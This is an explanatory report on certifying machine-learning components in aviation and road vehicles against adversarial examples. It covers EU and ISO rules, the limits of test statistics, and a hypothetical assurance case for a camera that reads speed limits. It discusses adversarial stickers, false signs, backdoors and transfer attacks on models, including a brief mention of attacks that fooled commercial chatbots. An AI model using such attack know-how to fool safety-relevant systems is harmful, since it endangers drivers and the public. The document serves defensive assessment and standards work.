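The Digital Omnibus expands the range of EU aviation rules that must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. This obligation applies to the institutions that write the rules, not to manufacturers. The European Parliament and Council stress that it should not interfere with the existing system for approving aircraft.

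Under aviation certification rules, a catastrophic failure condition in a large aeroplane should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Engineers can apply this target to a valve that wears out, but not to a programming mistake, which recurs every time the same conditions arise. Aviation authorities therefore assess software by how carefully the developers worked. The numerical target suits adversarial examples even less, because an attacker chooses when the conditions arise.

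The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) follows the same approach for machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper introduces "learning assurance", a set of planned actions meant to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Applicants have to check that the trained model is stable and works in adverse conditions. They should also identify security risks specific to machine learning that could affect safety, document how to reduce them, and check that the protection works. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a first set of more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

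SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked on a joint document for aircraft products that contain AI. It is known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, and its title describes it as a "process standard".

### Cars and neural networks in general

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It centres on an assurance argument, a structured case, with evidence for each step, that the AI system is safe enough for its task. For a network that reads traffic signs, the manufacturer would have to argue that the remaining misreadings do not create an unreasonable risk. As evidence, it could cite features outside the network, such as a map of speed limits or a memory of signs already detected, which made some printed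 attacks fail on commercial cars.

ISO/PAS 8800 mainly covers errors and insufficient performance. ISO/SAE 21434, which applies to vehicle electronics in general, covers deliberate attacks on vehicles. It requires a threat analysis and a "cybersecurity case", which is again an argument with supporting evidence.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is closer to the laboratory research. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the series among the published international standards. The first part surveys methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks and divides them into statistical, formal and empirical ones. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. The user chooses a property and a range of inputs, then tries to prove that the property holds across that range. The property might be that the network's answer stays the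 same. A manufacturer could follow the method correctly for changes of one brightness step without learning whether the network withstands changes of eight.

### A result, a process or a justification?

The texts differ in what an inspector would check. If a rule requires a result, the inspector tests the product. If it requires a process, the inspector checks whether the company took the required steps. If it requires a justification, the inspector checks whether the company's argument holds. The table lists the main type of requirement in each text, though most contain more than one.

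| Text | Legal force | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding on providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | A result ("resilient"), with no stated level |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; voluntary, but would give a presumption of conformity once harmonised | A process, with a justification for alternative measures |
| NIST terminology (2025) | Voluntary | None; it describes attacks and defences |
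| EASA concept paper (2024) | Guidance for applicants | A process, with evidence that it worked |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | A justification |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary | A process for proving a property that the user chooses |

Only the AI Act explicitly requires a result, and it leaves the level open, probably for practical reasons. No network has achieved 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, even on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, and a requirement of 40% would allow products that attackers can usually fool. Any such figure would also cover only one norm, giving manufacturers a strong incentive to train for that norm and neglect the rest.

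The choice also affects what happens after a successful attack. Suppose a researcher publishes a sticker that makes a certified system misidentify people. Under a rule that demanded complete resistance, the sticker alone would prove a breach. Under a process rule, the provider could reply that it had carried out every required test, and the researcher would have to show that it had skipped one or done it badly. If the provider had relied on a justification, they would dispute whether its threat model should have included such stickers.

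## What can a security certification of an ML component claim?

Whether a rule requires a result, a process or a justification, someone must eventually sign a statement about the machine-learning component. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and concluded that no certification method existed yet for machine-learning software. They excluded security on the grounds that it is a problem for all systems. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, identified seven main challenges and also left out cybersecurity. Both papers therefore considered certification only for networks that nobody is trying to fool.

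### From test results to a security claim

Unlike a reliability claim, which concerns the inputs a component will usually receive, a security claim concerns every input an attacker could choose. Testers can try only some of those inputs.

Testing a random sample can be enough to certify reliability. If a network correctly reads all 3,000 road signs in a random sample, a tester can be 95% confident that it misreads fewer than one in a thousand signs from the same source. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) proposed a certification scheme for the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA that relies on statistics of this kind. These statistics assume that the test data and the data encountered in use come from the same unchanging process. An attacker breaks this assumption by deliberately choosing inputs that the network gets wrong.

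Winter and colleagues limited their scheme to low-risk applications. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) has since announced a framework for safety-critical applications, with minimum requirements that depend on the risk. It again lists statistical tests on independent samples among its methods, and those tests have the same limit.

Testers can search for failures instead of sampling, but the robust accuracy they measure is only an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest attack within the same budget. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, attacked three networks that read German road signs, with a budget of 0.03, or nearly eight brightness steps. The fast gradient sign method lowered each network's accuracy by 0.84 to 1.33 percentage points, while ten steps of projected gradient descent lowered it by 41 to 47 points. A certifier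 who relied on the first attack would have approved networks that the second attack fooled on about half of the pictures.

Another problem is that nobody can write down exactly what the component should do. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, give the example of software that recognises a runway. No text can describe every way a runway may look in every kind of weather and light, so developers use millions of pictures and hope that these complete the description. To cover attacks, the developers would also have to specify which altered pictures still count as the same runway.

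*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), a study with co-authors from Germany's information-security agency, tried several such definitions on a road-sign classifier that was 99.0% accurate. At least 93.9% of its correct answers survived random noise, rotation or a uniform change in brightness. Almost none survived small changes chosen separately for each pixel, and very few survived a single sticker whose position, size and angle the testers could vary. The classifier withstood shifts on 94.7% of pictures and rescaling on 93.0%, but both together on only 85.5%. A certifier could keep adding definitions without ever knowing that the list was complete.

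Finally, the evidence behind a certification can lose its value after the certifier has signed, even if the product hasn't changed. Talluri cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, and two studies in which defences that use diffusion models to clean images failed once the attackers computed the gradients correctly. Proofs are safer, but Talluri also cites a test that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

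A certifier therefore cannot truthfully state that a component resists adversarial examples in general. The certifier can state the share of test inputs on which the attacks tried by a given date, within a given budget, fooled the component. If the component comes with robustness certificates, the certifier can also state the share of test inputs they cover.

### What happens after ten attempts?

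Even a correct percentage means little until someone says how often the attacker may try. The best network in the RobustBench ranking has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The other 26.29% of test pictures are ones that it gets wrong anyway or that an attacker can make it get wrong. If an attacker tries n independent pictures, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.7371ⁿ

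For ten pictures this is 1 − 0.047, or about 95%. The table also gives the result for three higher levels of robust accuracy, which no network has reached at this budget.

| Robust accuracy | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 26.3% | 60.0% | 95.3% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

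The calculation assumes that the attacker's pictures resemble random draws from the test set, that the attacker has the model, that any wrong answer will do and that a failed attempt has no consequences. Some of these assumptions exaggerate the danger. Ten photographs of one road sign are not independent, because if the first withstands the attack, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, the chance of success after ten attempts is still 26%, the same as after one. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer will also succeed less often. Excluding the 6.32% of pictures that the network misclassifies without any alteration lowers the chance after ten attempts to 91%.

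Other assumptions make the danger look smaller than it is. The 73.71% figure is an upper bound, and an attacker can start with pictures that look vulnerable instead of random ones. An attacker with a copy of the model can also test all ten attempts on that copy and submit only the picture that works, so the defender sees one input and none of the failed attempts.

Safety engineers work with much smaller numbers, but those describe random failures, such as a worn valve, that do not spread from one car to the next. An attacker who finds a sticker that fools a network can use it every day, wherever it is most dangerous. If the attacker publishes the pattern, every car with the same network may become vulnerable at once.

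### Should anyone certify such a component?

One answer is not to certify these components yet for use where an attacker has something to gain. Berghoff and colleagues wrote that using models as brittle as theirs in safety- and security-relevant applications "seems audacious". Robust accuracy has improved since 2021, but the table shows that repeated attempts would soon succeed even against a component with a much better score than today's.

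If certifiers refused to assess neural networks, however, buyers of products that contain them would have to rely on the vendor's claims. Such products are already on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* surveyed the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offered cameras that read road signs. The European Commission's *cybersecurity certification framework* lists biometric systems, which often use neural networks, among the products that vendors have been able to submit for voluntary certification since February 2025.

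Others would certify a component against a bounded threat model, as product certification already does. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, an accredited laboratory evaluates a product against defined security requirements and a national authority reviews its work. According to *SoK* (2026), more than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificates. A certificate does not guarantee that the product is unbreakable. Similarly, a safe's rating may state how many minutes it withstands a burglar with particular tools, and a buyer who knows this can have a guard check it more often.

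The comparison with safes has limits, because a burglar who opens one safe must spend the same time on the next, whereas a successful adversarial pattern takes almost no effort to copy. The bounds also have to match what an attacker would really do. Cullen, Montague and colleagues show in *Position* (2025) that a robustness certificate for one norm may cover only much smaller changes in another. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 does not even cover changing every value in a 224-by-224 photograph by one brightness step.

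Cullen and colleagues also worry that people will ignore the bounds. They argue that talk of "guaranteed" robustness may create more "security theater" than security, because a company that trusts the guarantee may neglect its other protections. They want developers to present certificates as assurances tied to a particular threat model, budget and kind of data. They acknowledge that partial protection may be better than none, but expect complacency to outweigh the benefit. This is a prediction, and they call for research into how users understand such certificates. *SoK* describes a similar gap in ordinary product certification between "conformant on paper" and "secure as deployed". Security economists blame this partly on vendors choosing and paying the laboratory.

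Someone would have to write suitable requirements before European certification could cover AI. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a presentation by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists evaluation standards made for machine learning among the things needed, as well as protection profiles with AI-specific controls. A protection profile is a set of security requirements for one type of product.

Attacks on a network and attacks on the product that contains it can have very different results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested three published sign-hiding attacks against four commercial cars, in 30 combinations of method, car, sign and substitute network. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when they transferred the attacks to other networks, but 28 of the 30 combinations never worked on the cars. Even so, a network that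 misreads altered signs clearly has a vulnerability of its own. The view that only the whole system deserves a certificate therefore overstates the case, as does a comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, that "the model is not where the vulnerability is" and that the AI system is.

The other two hid stop signs from the same car every time, but the same methods failed against its speed-limit recognition. A certifier could not have predicted this from the network's robust accuracy or from tests of another car model.

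The most defensible certificate makes a claim about the whole system under a bounded threat model, with the component's robust accuracy as one piece of evidence. Refusing certification is still better when the component's output alone can cause serious harm and the attacker can try as often as they like, as with an unattended door that opens whenever a camera recognises a face.

### An assurance case for a camera that reads speed limits

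Certifiers can organise such evidence in an assurance case, the kind of structured argument that ISO/PAS 8800 centres on. According to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), researchers have applied such methods to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and to the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move.

Intelligent speed assistance is a useful example. It reads the speed limit and either warns a speeding driver or reduces engine power. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how authorities approve these systems. The case below is hypothetical.

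The claim might have two parts. First, nobody can use altered signs to make the system decelerate the car at more than 3 m/s² or to stop the driver from overriding it. Second, when someone alters a sign in a way listed in the threat model, the system adopts a speed limit that is wrong by more than 20 km/h at most 5% of the time.

In the threat model, the attacker can buy the same car, copy its network and test stickers at home. The attacker can cover up to a quarter of a sign, or put up a false one, at a place and time of their choice. For example, they can pick a sign that drivers approach facing the evening sun. In a driving simulator, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combined an altered stop sign with severe sun glare and found a catastrophic loss of performance. Even small changes in the sun's height had a large effect.

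The threat model also assumes that the attacker cannot reach the car's software or map data and nobody planted a backdoor in the network. BSI, Germany's information-security agency, warns that tampering during training is more likely when developers use data or pre-trained models from outside. Testing the finished network may not reveal a backdoor, so the manufacturer would need separate evidence about its suppliers.

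Several kinds of evidence bear on the second part of the claim, and each leaves something out.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Official approval drive | The system usually finds the right limit on real roads | Vandalised or covered signs, blinding sun, fog |
| Random noise, tilting and dirt | The network copes with ordinary wear | Changes chosen to fool it |
| White-box attacks with simulated stickers | An upper bound on the network's robust accuracy | Better attacks |
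| Robustness certificates | Small pixel changes cannot alter certain answers | Stickers, which are far outside the certified budget |
| Printed attacks on the complete car | Network, memory and map work together under attack | Attacks and conditions that nobody tried |

The approval drive is the only one of these that the European Commission's rules clearly require. To pass, the system has to find the correct speed limit along 90% or more of the whole route, and along 80% or more of the part driven on each of three road types. Signs with significant damage, including vandalism, do not count. Excluding them is reasonable when testing ordinary reliability, but a system could pass and still misread every sign with a sticker on it.

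Tests on the complete car come closest to the claim, but they need many repetitions. The tests on commercial cars used three runs for each combination, at 5 miles per hour in a sunny rooftop car park. An attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. To be 95% confident that a particular attack works at most 5% of the time, testers need 59 independent attempts with no successes. They would have to repeat this for every type of attack, and the results would not rule out an attack they had not thought of.

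The residual risk depends on whether the system adopts a speed limit that is too high or too low. A speeding driver gets no warning if the limit is too high. If it is too low on a motorway, the system may start to slow the car. Braking from 120 to 30 km/h takes at least 8.3 seconds at the maximum permitted rate, and the driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder. An attentive driver should manage this, but a driver close behind may not expect the car to slow down. The manufacturer would have to explain why this risk is acceptable.

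The case should also name the events that reopen it, such as a published attack that exceeds 5% on a similar network, a new version of the network or camera, a new type of sign, or a report of deliberately altered signs on real roads. *E-LENS* (2025) points out that developers keep changing machine-learning components, so an assurance case has to keep up with changes in data and performance. The case also has to name someone responsible for looking for new attacks, or nobody will notice when one of these events occurs.

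This need lasts for many years. The European Commission requires the manufacturer to maintain the system's ordinary reliability for at least 14 years after building the car. In 2012, 14 years before 2026, nobody had yet described adversarial examples in deep networks.

### Would the safeguards fail together?

A system-level safeguard helps most when it fails for different reasons from the component it protects. Suppose an attack fools the camera 26% of the time and a second check fails 10% of the time. The attack gets past both 2.6% of the time if the failures are independent, but 26% of the time if whatever fools the camera also fools the check.

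Letting several networks vote, a common suggestion, can reduce errors less than expected. In Gao and colleagues' results, three networks misclassified 5.83%, 2.63% and 1.87% of ordinary pictures. If those errors were independent, at least two networks would be wrong on only about 0.3% of pictures. The majority vote was wrong on 2.12%, about seven times as often, and was slightly less accurate than the best network alone. The networks had different designs but learned from the same pictures, so they probably tended to misclassify the same signs.

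Gao and colleagues did better by averaging the networks' probabilities and giving more weight to networks that made fewer dangerous mistakes, which reduced the error rate on ordinary pictures to 1.60%. They also report that the combined system withstands attacks better than single networks do. But voting helps little when most of the networks are weak. Under projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.03, the individual networks were wrong on 53%, 43% and 45% of pictures. Even if these errors were independent, a majority would be wrong about 45% of the time. Independence is unlikely because attacks transfer between networks, and an attacker who knows about all three can target them together.

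Adding a second type of sensor is more promising for some tasks. A flat poster that makes a camera system detect an obstacle should not produce a matching radar echo. But radar cannot read printed numbers, so it doesn't help against a sticker that turns a 30 into an 80. Two types of sensor can also share a weakness. The University of Florida team found that repeated stripes misled several of the sensors it tested.

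A digital map is a better check on a speed limit, because putting a sticker on a sign does not change the map. The attacker can get around this check by choosing a place where the map is likely to be wrong, such as roadworks with temporary signs, where the car has to rely on the sign. A draft of the EU rules, marked up with changes proposed by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), states that real signs should always take precedence over other inputs. A manufacturer that follows this principle can have the car warn the driver when the sign and the map disagree, but cannot have it simply use the map's limit instead.

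Many cars also remember signs, so repeated attempts work against an attacker who is trying to hide one. Three of the four commercial cars tested remembered a sign for at least a minute after it had disappeared. Suppose a car gets 20 independent chances to read a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has to succeed all 20 times, which has only a 12% chance of happening. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* found that some hiding attacks with apparent success rates of 50 to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less once it took memory into account.

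The same memory helps an attacker who puts up a false sign. If the car has a 10% chance of accepting the false sign at each reading, it has an 88% chance of accepting it at least once in 20 readings, and will then store it. A manufacturer could require several consistent readings before the car accepts a sign, but this would make it easier to hide a real one.

Query limits restrict repeated attempts. With a robust accuracy of 73.71%, allowing three attempts instead of ten lowers the attacker's chance of success from 95% to 60%. But these limits work only if the attacker cannot practise elsewhere. Anyone can practise on a car they have bought, and attacks computed on public models fooled commercial chatbots almost as often without queries as with them.

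By definition, a person would still judge an adversarial example correctly, so a human reviewer and the network should fail on different inputs. But the reviewer has to see the input, and a system that refers inputs for review only when the network is unsure will not refer an altered picture that the network confidently misreads. Drivers always have the sign in front of them, but those who are used to the speed display may stop looking at signs. The European Commission's rules leave the driver responsible for observing the true limit, but this does not make the driver more attentive.

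Limiting what the output may trigger is the only one of these measures that does not depend on anyone detecting the attack. Speed assistance is allowed to slow a car only gently and must let the driver override it, whatever the network has read. A bank could let a model approve small loans and send large ones to an employee. Such limits cap the damage from each mistake, but an attacker may be able to cause a small mistake many times, so the bank would also need to limit the total amount the model can approve. The cap on braking gives no protection when the system reads too high a speed limit, because the danger then is that the driver is not warned.
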